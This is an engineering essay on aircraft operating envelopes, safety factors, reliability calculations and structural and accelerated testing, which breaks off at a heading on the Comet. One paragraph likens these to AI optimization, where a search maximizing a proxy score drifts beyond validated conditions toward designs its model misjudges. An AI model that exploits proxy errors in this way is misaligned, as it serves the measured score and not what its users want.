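# Operating envelopes, safety margins and launch decisions outside tested conditions, and what they suggest for AI optimization

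## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is the conditions under which the people responsible for a machine allow it to operate. It includes limits on quantities such as speed, load, temperature and altitude. These limits usually apply to combinations of quantities, because a speed that is harmless in level flight can break an aircraft in a steep pull-up. Engineers set the limits using tests and calculations, leave some margin before the point where they expect damage, and rely on pilots, operators or automatic controls to keep the machine within them.

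The quantities that define an envelope can describe more than the machine's motion. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort them into environmental quantities (air temperature, wind, ice), operational quantities (altitude, speed, angle of attack) and the health of the system. Health matters because a limit that is safe when every sensor works may be unsafe when one has failed.

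### The V-n diagram

The standard example is the V-n diagram of an aircraft, which plots load factor (n) against airspeed (V). Load factor is lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 in steady level flight. To turn or pull up, the aircraft needs more lift than its weight, and the load factor rises. In a level turn it equals 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank gives a load factor of 2. Pilots call this "pulling 2 g", and everyone on board feels twice as heavy.

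Take an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight. A wing stalls when it meets the air at so steep an angle that the flow breaks away and lift can rise no further. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed, so the highest load factor it can reach is

n = (V / stall speed in level flight)²

At 200 knots that comes to (200 / 100)² = 4. The pilot can pull at most 4 g at that speed, and trying to pull more will stall the wing. The Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* gives the same relation solved for stall speed, which under load is the level-flight stall speed times the square root of n. On the diagram, this relation forms the stall boundary, a curve that rises more and more steeply to the right. The aircraft cannot hold steady flight above it.

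The top of the envelope is a horizontal line at the limit load factor, where the constraint is structural strength. In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification code for large aeroplanes, *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* (2016) and the paragraphs that follow it set the minimum positive limit between 2.5 and 3.8, depending on weight. If the example aircraft has a limit of 2.5, its stall boundary meets the structural line at 100 × √2.5, or about 158 knots. Engineers call this the corner speed or manoeuvring speed.

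Below the corner speed of 158 knots, the wing stalls before it can be overloaded, so a pilot who pulls the controls fully back loses lift but does not break the wings. Above that speed, the wing can exceed the structure's load limit before it stalls. At 200 knots it can produce 4 g, while the limit is 2.5 g, and in an aircraft without automatic protection only the pilot's restraint prevents an overload. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University cautions that flying below the corner speed protects against abrupt control inputs but does not guarantee protection against a severe gust.

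The right-hand edge is the design dive speed, the highest speed for which the designers have to show that the structure is strong enough. The simplest way to satisfy EASA is to set the design cruising speed at no more than 0.8 of the dive speed, so a dive speed of 400 knots would allow a cruising speed of up to 320 knots. The United States text, eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds*, has the same ratio. A manufacturer who wants a smaller gap can justify it by calculating the effect of an upset. In the calculation, the aircraft starts at cruising speed, drops onto a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, flies that path for 20 seconds and pulls out at 1.5 g. The gap has to cover the speed it gains, and must also be wide enough for gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes. The lower boundary, for manoeuvres that push the aircraft down, is a load factor of −1 up to cruising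 speed, which then shrinks in a straight line to zero at the dive speed.

All of this describes the aircraft at one weight. If the example aircraft carries less fuel and cargo, so that it weighs 64 per cent as much, its level-flight stall speed falls to 80 knots, because stall speed varies with the square root of weight. The corner speed falls in proportion, to about 126 knots. A pilot who remembered only the figure of 158 would wrongly believe that, between 126 and 158 knots, the wing would still stall before exceeding its load-factor limit. The familiar diagram is one slice through an envelope with many more dimensions, so the person using it has to know which weight and other conditions it assumes.

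Gust loads are plotted on a separate diagram. A rising air current tilts the flow onto the wing and adds lift, and the added load factor grows in direct proportion to airspeed. A gust that adds 1 g at 160 knots adds 2 g at 320. If the example aircraft is flying at 1 g, that gust takes it to 2 g at the lower speed, which is inside the envelope, and to 3 g at the higher speed, which is outside it. This happens without the pilot moving the controls. Designers therefore have to allow for what the surroundings may do to an aircraft in normal flight, as well as limit what the crew may do.

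### Limit load, ultimate load and margin

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016) defines limit loads as the largest loads that engineers expect in service, so "limit" here does not mean the load at which something breaks. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 for most aircraft structure. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. It must carry ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing, though some permanent bending is acceptable.

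Margin of safety is a separate quantity, though people often confuse it with the factor. It is the strength left over after the engineer has applied the factor, as a fraction. If the limit load on a fitting is 100 kilonewtons and tests show that the fitting holds 165, then

margin of safety = 165 / (1.5 × 100) − 1 = 0.10

or 10 per cent. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, explain how to read the result. The sign tells the engineer whether the structure meets its requirement, and the size tells how much further the loads could grow before it no longer did. A margin of zero sounds alarming and is in fact a pass: the fitting still holds one and a half times the worst load that anyone expects. A fitting that held only 140 kilonewtons would have a margin of about −0.07 and would fail its requirement, yet it would probably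 never break in service. What it would lack is part of the allowance for things the engineers did not know.

All of this depends on the limit load, which is itself a prediction. For aircraft, Larsen and Raju write, it is the largest load expected on the structure over its whole life and across the entire fleet, and long experience with many similar machines makes that figure well defined. Spacecraft designers have much less evidence to draw on. They use the largest load they anticipate in a particular event or mission, and usually include an extra uncertainty factor in the reported figure because the environment is hard to characterize. The term "limit load" may therefore refer to figures based on very different amounts of evidence.

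In the example aircraft, the limit load factor of 2.5 gives an ultimate load factor of 3.75. At 200 knots the wing can generate a load factor of 4, so a hard enough pull would exceed the load the structure is required to survive, even with the full factor of safety included.

### Permitted, validated, survivable

The diagram shows three nested regions. The innermost is the permitted envelope, where crews may fly. The next is the validated region, where tests, or models checked by tests, have shown that the aircraft works. The outermost contains every condition the aircraft would survive, and nobody knows exactly where it ends.

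Speed limits show the gap between permitted and validated most clearly. Crews may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed. EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* (2003) and the paragraphs after it cap this speed at the design cruising speed and require it to be far enough below the dive speed that accidentally reaching the dive speed is "highly improbable". In the example, the maximum operating speed is at most 320 knots, with strength shown to 400 knots. Similarly, the red line on a light aircraft's airspeed indicator may be no higher than 0.9 of the design dive speed, according to *By The Book*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

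Other quantities may have no such gap. EASA sets the permitted extremes of altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope at the values for which the manufacturer has shown compliance. The difference makes some sense, because an aircraft can exceed its speed limit within seconds, while the crew can check the airport temperature before take-off. But a crew operating at the temperature limit has less tested margin than a crew flying at the speed limit, and an operator who assumes that every published limit includes a comfortable margin will sometimes be wrong.

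The validated region has no single edge either, because different dangers call for different evidence. Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the motion of a wing or control surface and can eventually tear it apart. The United States Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), asks manufacturers to show freedom from flutter to 15 per cent beyond the design dive speed, which is 460 knots in the example. Test pilots need only fly up to a demonstrated dive speed, and analysis, supported by ground and wind-tunnel tests, covers the rest. The same guidance lists effects that analysis cannot yet handle, including shock waves, buffeting and the rapid oscillation of control surfaces known as buzz, and asks manufacturers to evaluate them in flight. The manufacturer therefore has evidence about flutter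 between the demonstrated dive speed and 460 knots, but rather little about buzz.

Engineers know the survivable region from scattered points. They may load a wing on a ground rig until it breaks, most often by buckling of the upper skin, which locates the boundary for one wing under one pattern of load. A crew that strays to 2.8 g and lands safely has located a point inside the region, but has not shown that 2.8 g is acceptable. The skin may have wrinkled, which is why Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University calls for a careful inspection after any flight beyond the limit load factor. Another aircraft of the same type, older or differently loaded, might also have fared worse. Survival outside the envelope is therefore weak evidence about where the danger starts, though people can easily mistake it for strong evidence.

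### Interpolation and extrapolation

Nobody can test every point in an envelope, so engineers test some and infer the rest. Inferring between tested points is interpolation, and inferring beyond them is extrapolation, which IEEE's overview *Extrapolation* describes as extending a fitted model or trend past the range of the observed data. Penn State's statistics course page *Extrapolation* calls the range of the data the scope of the model. In its example, a study counted bacterial colonies at concentrations from 0 to 5.80 millilitres per plate, so the fitted equation has that scope and is generally dangerous to use at higher concentrations.

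A formula that fits the test data doesn't show where it stops being a safe guide. Suppose test pilots stall the example aircraft in pull-ups at 110, 130 and 150 knots and record 1.21, 1.69 and 2.25 g. The curve n = (V / 100)² passes exactly through all three points. At 140 knots it gives 1.96 g, and there is good reason to believe that figure. At 200 knots it gives 4 g, which may be right about the lift. But the aircraft may still be unable to perform the manoeuvre, because the structure may fail first, and measurements of lift give no information about the strength of the wing. At 600 knots the curve gives 36 g, which is a meaningless figure for this aircraft.

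In each of the bad cases, a different physical process has taken over. The squared relation holds while air flows over the wing in roughly the same pattern at every speed. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form and the pattern changes. According to an AOPA article on jets, the shock moves backwards as speed increases and can carry the centre of lift with it, which pitches the aircraft unexpectedly. If the shock reaches the control surfaces, their behaviour becomes unpredictable. These effects come on gradually, but flutter can start more abruptly, since a vibration that dies away at every tested speed may grow at one only slightly higher. More data from inside the tested range would make the fitted curve more precise but would not necessarily reveal either problem.

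Certification rules depend on engineers extrapolating beyond what they have tested. When a manufacturer measures loads in flight to check its calculations, EASA says that the tests need not go beyond about 80 per cent of limit load, or roughly 2 g for the example aircraft. The manufacturer calculates the loads above that level and has to justify the extrapolation. If the calculated loads differ from the measured ones, and especially if they are too low, EASA wants the manufacturer to review the parts of the analysis and find the cause, and discourages a blanket correction factor. For instance, a discrepancy that changes with speed relative to the speed of sound points to the part of the model that handles the compression of air. A correction factor would make the numbers agree inside the tested range, but the error could still grow outside it.

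The reliability of an extrapolation depends on how far it goes beyond the data and how well people understand the mechanism that produced the data. Engineers can extrapolate from 80 to 100 per cent of limit load with a calculation that is based on known mechanics and checked piece by piece. But a trend through a few points supports only a short extrapolation when its cause is not settled. The engineers who had to judge the space shuttle Challenger's seals in January 1986 were close to this position, with a launch planned for a morning colder than any previous launch.

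The same difficulty arises when an optimizer leaves the tested range. An optimizer searches many options for the one with the highest score, which is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its users want. Suppose a program searches for the wing with the least predicted drag, using a model that engineers have checked against ordinary wings. Designs whose drag the model underestimates score better than they should, and the largest errors are likely to be among shapes that nobody has tested. The search therefore tends to end at or beyond the edge of the conditions in which someone checked the score. Pilots mostly leave the tested range by accident, but optimization tends to lead there even when it works as intended, which is why envelopes and margins interest people who work on AI.

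## How safety factors are chosen and what they cover

Aircraft engineers have multiplied limit load by 1.5 since the early 1930s. According to the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-17-3F*, generations of them accepted the number "mostly without questioning the origin of the factor". The factor came from a judgement, based on limited data, about aircraft that were already flying.

### How the Air Corps arrived at 1.5

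Early aircraft builders chose their own safety margins. In a 1900 letter, Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight (quoted in Muller and Schmid, *Factor of Safety*, 1978). By the 1920s the US Army was setting a load factor that each type of aircraft had to withstand without breaking. Engineers generally assumed that pilots would use about half of it, which implied a factor of safety of 2. But no rule kept pilots to half, and measurements in flight soon showed them going well beyond it. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled a fighter up sharply and recorded 7.8 g in an aircraft designed for 8.5. The Army later raised the required load factor for fighters to 12.

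In tests that one team of engineers reported in 1930, pilots took a fighter designed for 12 g up to 9 g, and the loads on its tail reached about two-thirds of the design loads. The team assumed that the factor of safety should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another team took the same measurements, assumed a factor of 1.5, and found the design loads about right, since two-thirds is 1 divided by 1.5. Each team's conclusion depended on the factor it had assumed. Muller and Schmid write that nobody could support either value statistically, and that the wing's ratio of 12 g to 9 g could have suggested a factor as low as 1.33.

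The best argument for the lower factor was that aircraft were regularly flying to two-thirds of their design loads without structural damage. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934, when it also adopted an early form of the V-n diagram. The factor depended on the diagram, because a multiple of "the largest load in service" means little until that load has a limit. A. Epstein, who wrote Air Corps structural specifications in the 1930s, later called 1.5 an opinion of what was representative of service flying. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, liked it because dividing the existing design loads by 1.5 instead of 2 allowed pilots higher loads without any aircraft having to be strengthened.

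Sources disagree on whether the factor of 1.5 came from the properties of aluminium. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) repeats a popular account in which engineers took the ratio of the metal's breaking stress to its yield stress, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. It gives this ratio as 1.5 for 17ST, the common alloy of the time. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) rejects the account. It reproduces a table from 1940 in which ordinary 17ST sheet has a ratio of 1.72 and other aircraft materials range from 1.25 to 1.85. A newer alloy, 24ST, did have a ratio near 1.5, but the Air Corps had already chosen its factor for tails by then.

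Other countries used different factors. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) records a British factor of 2 until 1936 and a German one that moved between 2 and 1.8. The higher German factor did not necessarily make aircraft stronger. For very heavy aircraft, the American rules led to an ultimate load factor of 3.75, while the German rules multiplied a smaller limit load factor, 2.0, by 1.8 to give 3.6. Comparing two designs by their factors of safety without comparing their limit loads can therefore make the weaker one appear stronger.

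### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The spacecraft factor of 1.4 began with the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane the US Air Force was developing around 1960. Its engineers questioned whether the booster needed a factor of 1.5. They wanted to save weight, but they were unsure how large pressurized tanks would behave under flight loads and heat. They settled on 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against yielding. According to Zipay and colleagues, the engineers meant the 1.4 only for that booster, and only together with the 1.1. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0. In 1996 a working group of NASA structural engineers made 1.4 the minimum for metal structures, based on their shared judgement, and saw no reason to set different values for crewed and robotic spacecraft.

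NASA made up for some of the lost reserve by controlling the loads. It updated the ascent software on launch day, restricted how vehicles flew during re-entry, and used flight measurements to correct its structural models. A smaller factor is easier to justify when operators can keep the vehicle closer to the conditions its designers assumed.

Lowering the safety factor saves less weight than people tend to expect. Using a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 per cent of structural weight, and going to 1.25 saves about 10.5 per cent. They illustrate the added risk with a simple model, which assumes that loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that the structure breaks exactly at ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, the breaking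 point is at 4.5 standard deviations, and about 3 loads in a million exceed it. With a factor of 1.4, it is at 4.2 and about 13 in a million exceed it, so under these assumptions the 4 per cent weight saving roughly quadruples the risk.

Some parts of the space shuttle were allowed even lower factors, such as 1.25 for the external fuel tank under steady, predictable loads like weight and constant thrust. Raju and colleagues accept that a long record of flights, manufacturing data and tests justified the tank's factor, but they found the usual reason for such reductions inadequate. Engineers would argue that the loads were well known, but that argument had already been used to justify the reduction from 1.5 to 1.4 and could not justify a second one. They add that engineers cannot simply extrapolate from the record to a lower value, because the factor rests on past experience and no physical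 theory predicts it.

### What the reserve is for

Zipay and colleagues list three purposes of the safety factor. It allows for unintended loads above the limit load, for the structure bending further than it would at that load, and for parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within the manufacturing tolerance.

Aircraft sometimes meet loads above their design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell 30,000 feet, with forces of up to 5 g on the people aboard, and landed safely. That is about twice the usual limit for such a heavy aircraft and well above the 3.75 g that the safety factor would guarantee, so luck also played a part. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji after meeting a gust far beyond its design limit.

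Their list of what the factor does not cover is longer, and engineers disregard it more often. It includes errors in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in material strength, and manufacturing mistakes such as a badly drilled hole. If the extra strength saves a structure with a missing fastener, they consider that luck, which nobody should plan on.

Other authorities disagree about what the factor should cover. Ebner thought it should cover errors in the calculated stresses. Raju and colleagues, who also worked for NASA, say it covers uncertainty about analysis and materials but not about external loads, which is nearly the reverse of Zipay's position. The European space standard, ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, has separate factors for several of these dangers and states that none of them covers "a lack of engineering effort".

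| Source of trouble | Zipay and colleagues | Raju and colleagues | Ebner | ECSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads higher than assumed | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered to a chosen probability |
| Inaccurate analysis | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Separate model factor |
| Ordinary variation in materials | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary variation in manufacture | Only thickness within tolerance | Covered | Covered | Covered |

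The history does not settle the matter in Zipay's favour. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch considered lowering the factor, but dropped the idea after hearing that the factor was tied to fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in thickness. Zipay's list makes more sense as a rule about who may use the reserve. The metal resists a load whatever its cause, but if the analyst relies on the factor to excuse a rough calculation, less strength is left for an operator who relies on it to excuse an overload. Suppose a part is 20 per cent weaker than the analyst calculated and meets a load 20 per cent above the limit. The ratio of its strength to the load is then 1.5 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 1, so it is on the point of breaking.

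Engineers disagree in a similar way about untested structures. Some spacecraft engineers came to treat a factor of 2 as a substitute for testing, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable. Raju and colleagues, however, recommend higher factors where engineers rely on analysis alone. The extra strength helps if the analysis is roughly right, but it may be useless if the load travels through a part that the analyst thought carried none, or if the material is brittle and a small crack can break it.

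### Measuring the risk directly

A factor of safety does not tell anyone how likely a structure is to fail. To estimate that, an engineer needs to know how much the strength and the load vary, as well as their typical values. Call the strength R (for resistance) and the load S. The structure fails when S is greater than R, so that R − S is negative. If the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution, then R − S is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero:

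β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below −β.

Two parts can have the same ratio of mean strength to mean load but very different probabilities of failure. A timber beam and a steel rod might each have a mean strength of 150 kilonewtons and a mean load of 100, a ratio of 1.5. If the beam's strength and load have standard deviations of 12 and 15, its reliability index is 50 / √(144 + 225), or about 2.6, and its probability of failure is about 0.5 per cent. If both standard deviations for the rod are 5, its index is 50 / √(25 + 25), or about 7.1, and its calculated probability of failure is below one in a trillion.

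Aircraft practice is more careful than this because it compares a high figure for the load, called the limit load, with a low figure for the strength, rather than comparing means. For metals and composites, engineers mostly use A-basis and B-basis values for strength. At least 99 per cent of the material should exceed the A-basis value, and at least 90 per cent should exceed the B-basis value, each with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers generally use A-basis values for a part whose failure alone could make the whole structure fail, and may use B-basis values where neighbouring parts would take over the load.

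Because of the confidence requirement, designers can count on more of a material's strength when they have tested more specimens. Suppose tests on an alloy give a mean strength of 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 20. If those figures come from 10 specimens, the A-basis value is about 420. With the same mean and standard deviation from 100 specimens, it rises to about 446, and with unlimited data it would approach 453. Zipay and colleagues object to using the factor of safety to cover material variation because the strength value already accounts for it.

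### Partial factors

Codes for buildings and bridges split the single safety factor into several partial factors. In the simplest case, the engineer multiplies a high estimate of the load by one factor, divides a low estimate of the strength by another, and checks that the strength is still larger than the load. The general form in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* allows each load and each resistance its own factor, with further allowances for uncertain models and for how many people would be in or near the structure.

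The load on the beam exceeds about 125 kilonewtons only 5 per cent of the time, and the beam's strength falls below about 130 only 5 per cent of the time. For the rod, the corresponding figures are about 108 and 142. If a code sets a load factor of 1.15 and a strength factor of 1.1, the engineer multiplies each load by the first and divides each strength by the second, without calculating a probability. The beam then has to resist 143 kilonewtons with a usable strength of 118, so it fails the check. The rod has to resist 124 with a usable strength of 129, so it passes.

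A committee uses the probabilities earlier, when it chooses the factors and tries to set them so that typical designs reach a target reliability index. In the Eurocodes, the European structural standards, the usual target for an ordinary building is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a calculated failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The Eurocodes recommend a factor of 1.35 on permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.5 on variable loads, such as crowds, because engineers can predict permanent loads better. Designs match the target only approximately. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project at the Technical University of Munich, points out that codes use simplified models, often chosen to err on the safe side, which add strength that the factors don't include.

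Splitting the factor also lets engineers remove part of it as they learn more. ECSS gives 1.2 as a typical model factor for a new satellite, and allows it to fall to 1.0 once tests agree with the mathematical model. A typical factor for joints is also 1.2, so early in development a joint's ordinary factor of safety might be multiplied by a further 1.44. Most of the people working on the joint would know which part of that they could hope to remove.

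### Should probabilities replace factors?

The beam and the rod illustrate the case for replacing safety factors with calculated probabilities. Raju and colleagues complain that the traditional method does not measure reliability, so a designer cannot tell which change would improve it most. Some parts of a vehicle end up far stronger than others, and their extra weight does not strengthen the weak parts. Calculated probabilities would let engineers move material to where it reduces the risk.

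The US Air Force tried this in the 1950s with missiles, which seemed ideal because they carried nobody and flew only once. Muller and Schmid report that the necessary data never became available, and missiles kept a fixed factor of 1.25.

More data would help with that difficulty, but might not help with one that Hansson (2006) raises in *Safe Design*. He lists five things that safety factors are supposed to protect against: higher loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, and human error. Engineers can often estimate probability distributions for loads and material strength, although the data rarely show the shape of the tails, where failures occur. He sees no reliable way to quantify the other three, since a calculation can hardly correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

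The steel rod's apparently excess strength protects against mistakes in the analysis. Its index of 7.1 is far above the target of 3.8, so an engineer who trusted the probabilities could reduce its mean strength from 150 to about 127. If the rod were really 20 per cent weaker than calculated, the original design would have a mean strength of 120 and fail about 0.2 per cent of the time. The reduced design would have a mean strength of about 101.5 and fail about 42 per cent of the time.

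Engineers could include the chance of a mistake in a probabilistic calculation, but the number would be largely a guess, and a designer under pressure to save weight would have a motive to guess low. A fixed safety factor is cruder but harder to argue away one assumption at a time. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, should in principle handle every uncertainty. He observes that in practice engineers still add quality assurance and design structures to survive local damage.

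*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both probabilistic methods and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers decide which dangers to tackle first and judge whether a measure has worked, while factors are indispensable where no meaningful probability exists. That seems right, but factors have limits too. A factor of 1.5 will absorb a 20 per cent mistake but not a 50 per cent one. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about building codes, think the attention paid to partial factors hides the greatest danger to the public, gross error in design or construction.

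Another advantage of safety factors is that engineers can check them. To confirm a factor of 1.5, they can load one structure to 1.5 times its limit load and see whether it holds. Confirming a failure probability of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, by trial alone, would take about three million trials without a failure.

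## Qualification, proof and ultimate-load tests

Engineers load one structure to 1.5 times its limit load to learn about every copy of it. How much they learn depends on how harsh the test is and how closely the test article resembles the copies that go into service.

A qualification test checks a design. Engineers build a representative article, put it through conditions harsher than they expect in service, and usually retire it afterwards because it may have hidden damage. An ultimate-load test is a qualification test of strength. A proof test checks an individual item that will go into service, so the load must be high enough to break a weak item but low enough not to damage a good one. Some spacecraft programmes cannot afford a separate test article, so they qualify the design on the flight hardware, which ECSS calls a protoflight test. The spacecraft then launches with some of its life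 already used up.

Passing a test at the expected loads shows only that one article could do its job once. It does not show whether the article passed comfortably or narrowly, and the next one off the production line might be slightly weaker. Passing a harsher test shows that the article has some margin. If engineers keep increasing the load until the article breaks, they also learn where it breaks and whether they had predicted it.

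The test article is never quite the same as the product, so European launcher engineers adjust the test load to allow for the difference. If the factor of safety is 1.25 and the metal in the test article is 4 per cent thicker than in the calculations, they raise the test load to 1.25 × 1.04 = 1.30 times limit load. ECSS describes a similar correction for when the test rig leaves out neighbouring structure that would change the stresses in flight.

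### Breaking a wing

In January 1995 Boeing put the second 777 off its assembly line into a rig that applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. The wings broke at 154 per cent of the largest expected load, according to the caption to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. The requirement was 150 per cent, so the margin of safety was 154 / 150 − 1, or about 0.03.

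Airbus fell short by about the same amount in February 2006. An A380 wing broke between the inner and outer engines at 145 per cent of limit load, a margin of about −0.03, with its tip bent upwards by more than 24 feet, according to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) points out that the wing had already carried its full limit load.

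Airbus did not repeat the test. FlightGlobal reported the following month that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of the company's majority owner, had ruled that out and expected at most minor local reinforcement. Airbus later added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement to the wing and relied on analysis to show that the strengthened design would reach 150 per cent. European and US regulators certified the aircraft in December 2006. The extrapolation they accepted was short, because the test had checked the calculations up to 145 per cent. The test had also shown exactly which part of the wing needed more metal.

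Where a structure breaks can be as informative as the load that breaks it. When Boeing tested a wing box for its 787, engineers raised the load in steps of 10 per cent to 130 per cent of limit load, then increased it steadily until the box failed. A Boeing vice-president told FlightGlobal that it failed "in the location we had expected". That is good evidence for the model behind the prediction, because a model with two errors that cancel can give the right breaking load by luck, but is less likely to give the right location as well. Boeing later tested a complete 787 to 150 per cent of limit load. A test that ends at that point without a break gives a lower limit on the strength but little evidence about what would fail first.

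Sometimes the structural model is wrong. In *Structural Testing of the Technology Integration Box Beam*, Griffin describes a full-size section of a composite wing that Lockheed engineers had designed and analysed. It failed under combined bending and twisting at 125 per cent of limit load, during a test meant to reach ultimate load.

### Proof loads and the weak tail

The timber beams in the earlier reliability calculation had a mean strength of 150 kilonewtons, and about 0.5 per cent of them would fail. Suppose the builder now loads every beam to 135 kilonewtons before installing it. About 11 per cent of them break, and the builder throws those away. If f(r) is the original distribution of strength, the distribution among the survivors is

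f(r) / P(strength > 135) for r above 135, and zero below

The test has cut off the lower tail of the strength distribution and scaled up the rest so that the total probability is still one. The average strength rises only from 150 to about 152, but the probability of failure falls to about 0.12 per cent, because the beams that broke in the yard would have accounted for most of the failures. If the builder could also guarantee that no load would exceed 135, the surviving beams would never fail.

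This reasoning holds only if the test doesn't weaken the beams. A beam that could have held 137 kilonewtons may crack internally at 135 and then hold only 120. The builder installs it with more confidence than before, although the test has made it worse. The danger is greatest for the weakest survivors, the beams the test was meant to deal with, because they came closest to breaking.

Strength may also decline after a proof test, through rot in timber or corrosion and fatigue in metal. Engineers can repeat the test at intervals, but that protects people only if the strength cannot fall from the proof load to the service load between tests.

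### How many tests are enough

Suppose a part has reliability R, meaning that it passes a given test with probability R. If the trials are independent, the chance that n parts all pass is R multiplied by itself n times. With R at 0.95, a run of 59 passes has a probability of 0.048. An engineer who sees 59 passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the reliability is at least 95 per cent. In general,

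n = ln 0.05 / ln R

rounded up. For a reliability of 99.9 per cent the answer is 2,995 tests. Each extra nine multiplies the number by about ten, and a single failure along the way means that the engineer needs still more.

Manufacturers can test one wing rather than 2,995 because they test it well beyond limit load and already know roughly how much strength varies from wing to wing. Suppose the strength of wings of the same design follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the mean, and one wing survives 1.5 times limit load. That wing may have been unusually strong. In a pessimistic case, where only 5 per cent of wings would have passed the test, the mean strength is about 1.39 times limit load. Limit load is then 5.6 standard deviations below the mean, and about one wing in 80 million would fail at it. If the engineers had tested the same wing only to limit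 load, the same pessimistic assumption would imply that 95 per cent of wings would fail at that load.

That impressive figure depends mostly on the assumed scatter. If the standard deviation is 15 per cent instead of 5, the same successful test is compatible with about 13 per cent of wings failing at limit load. One test cannot show which standard deviation is right. Engineers have to estimate the scatter from other evidence, such as tests on many small samples of the material and long experience of building similar structures. For a new material or manufacturing method, they may not have that evidence.

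### Speeding up time

Engineers face a similar problem with parts that have to last for decades. They often respond by testing at a higher temperature, since heat speeds up many chemical reactions. The Arrhenius relation gives the acceleration:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the barrier molecules must cross to react. A higher barrier makes the reaction more sensitive to temperature.

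If an electronic part will operate at 55°C and fails by a process with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, that process runs about 78 times as fast at 125°C. A test of 1,000 hours in an oven at 125°C is then equivalent to 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. If the activation energy is actually 0.5 electronvolts, the process runs only 22 times as fast, and the same test covers about two and a half years. Engineers measure the activation energy by running tests at several temperatures and plotting the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/T, which should give a straight line. A bend in the line suggests that different processes cause failure at different temperatures.

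They may miss the bend if the other process matters only below the temperatures they tested. Suppose the part also corrodes, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, and in normal use corrosion would destroy it after 20,000 hours. Heating it to 125°C speeds up the corrosion only 6.5 times, so 1,000 hours in the oven corrode it about as much as 6,500 hours of normal use. The part passes and the engineer concludes that it will last at least 78,000 hours, but it fails after 20,000. Harsher test conditions do not always put more stress on the weak point. NASA found that the heat shield of its Orion capsule lost material under milder heating than it had used in ground tests.

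Phoenix, Kezirian and Murthy analyse a careful test of this kind in *Bayes Analysis and Reliability Implications of Stress-Rupture Testing a Kevlar/Epoxy COPV*. The space shuttle carried pressure vessels wrapped in Kevlar fibre, which can break after a long time under a steady load. Engineers disagreed about how close the fibres were to their breaking stress. Two models gave estimates of 60 and 65 per cent of that stress, and the difference had a large effect on the predicted lifetime. The engineers held one vessel at its maximum operating pressure and warmed it so that it aged about 40 times as fast. They kept to temperatures that such vessels had typically already reached while being filled, so the heat was less likely to cause a new kind of damage.

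Phoenix and colleagues first gave the two models equal odds. They calculated that if the vessel survived long enough, the probability of the optimistic model would rise to 0.95, because the vessel would be 19 times as likely to last that long under that model as under the other. The predicted chance of failure for the other vessels would then fall by a factor of about ten. But the test provided very little information about how much lifetimes vary from one vessel to another. They estimated that engineers would need to test at least six vessels to settle that question as convincingly.

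Fatigue tests on aircraft save time by leaving out the quiet periods between loads. Boeing (1997) reported that a 777 airframe had gone through 120,000 simulated flights, equal to 60 years of service, in a little over two years. The test used the loads of ordinary operation, so it was less likely to cause an unrealistic kind of failure. But leaving out the quiet periods does not speed up corrosion, which depends on elapsed time as well as the number of flights. Fatigue life also varies a great deal between copies of the same structure, so manufacturers test for several lifetimes. According to Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026), the plan for that aircraft is three lifetimes, and the test had passed 63,000 cycles by July 2026.

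### The Comet's test fuselage

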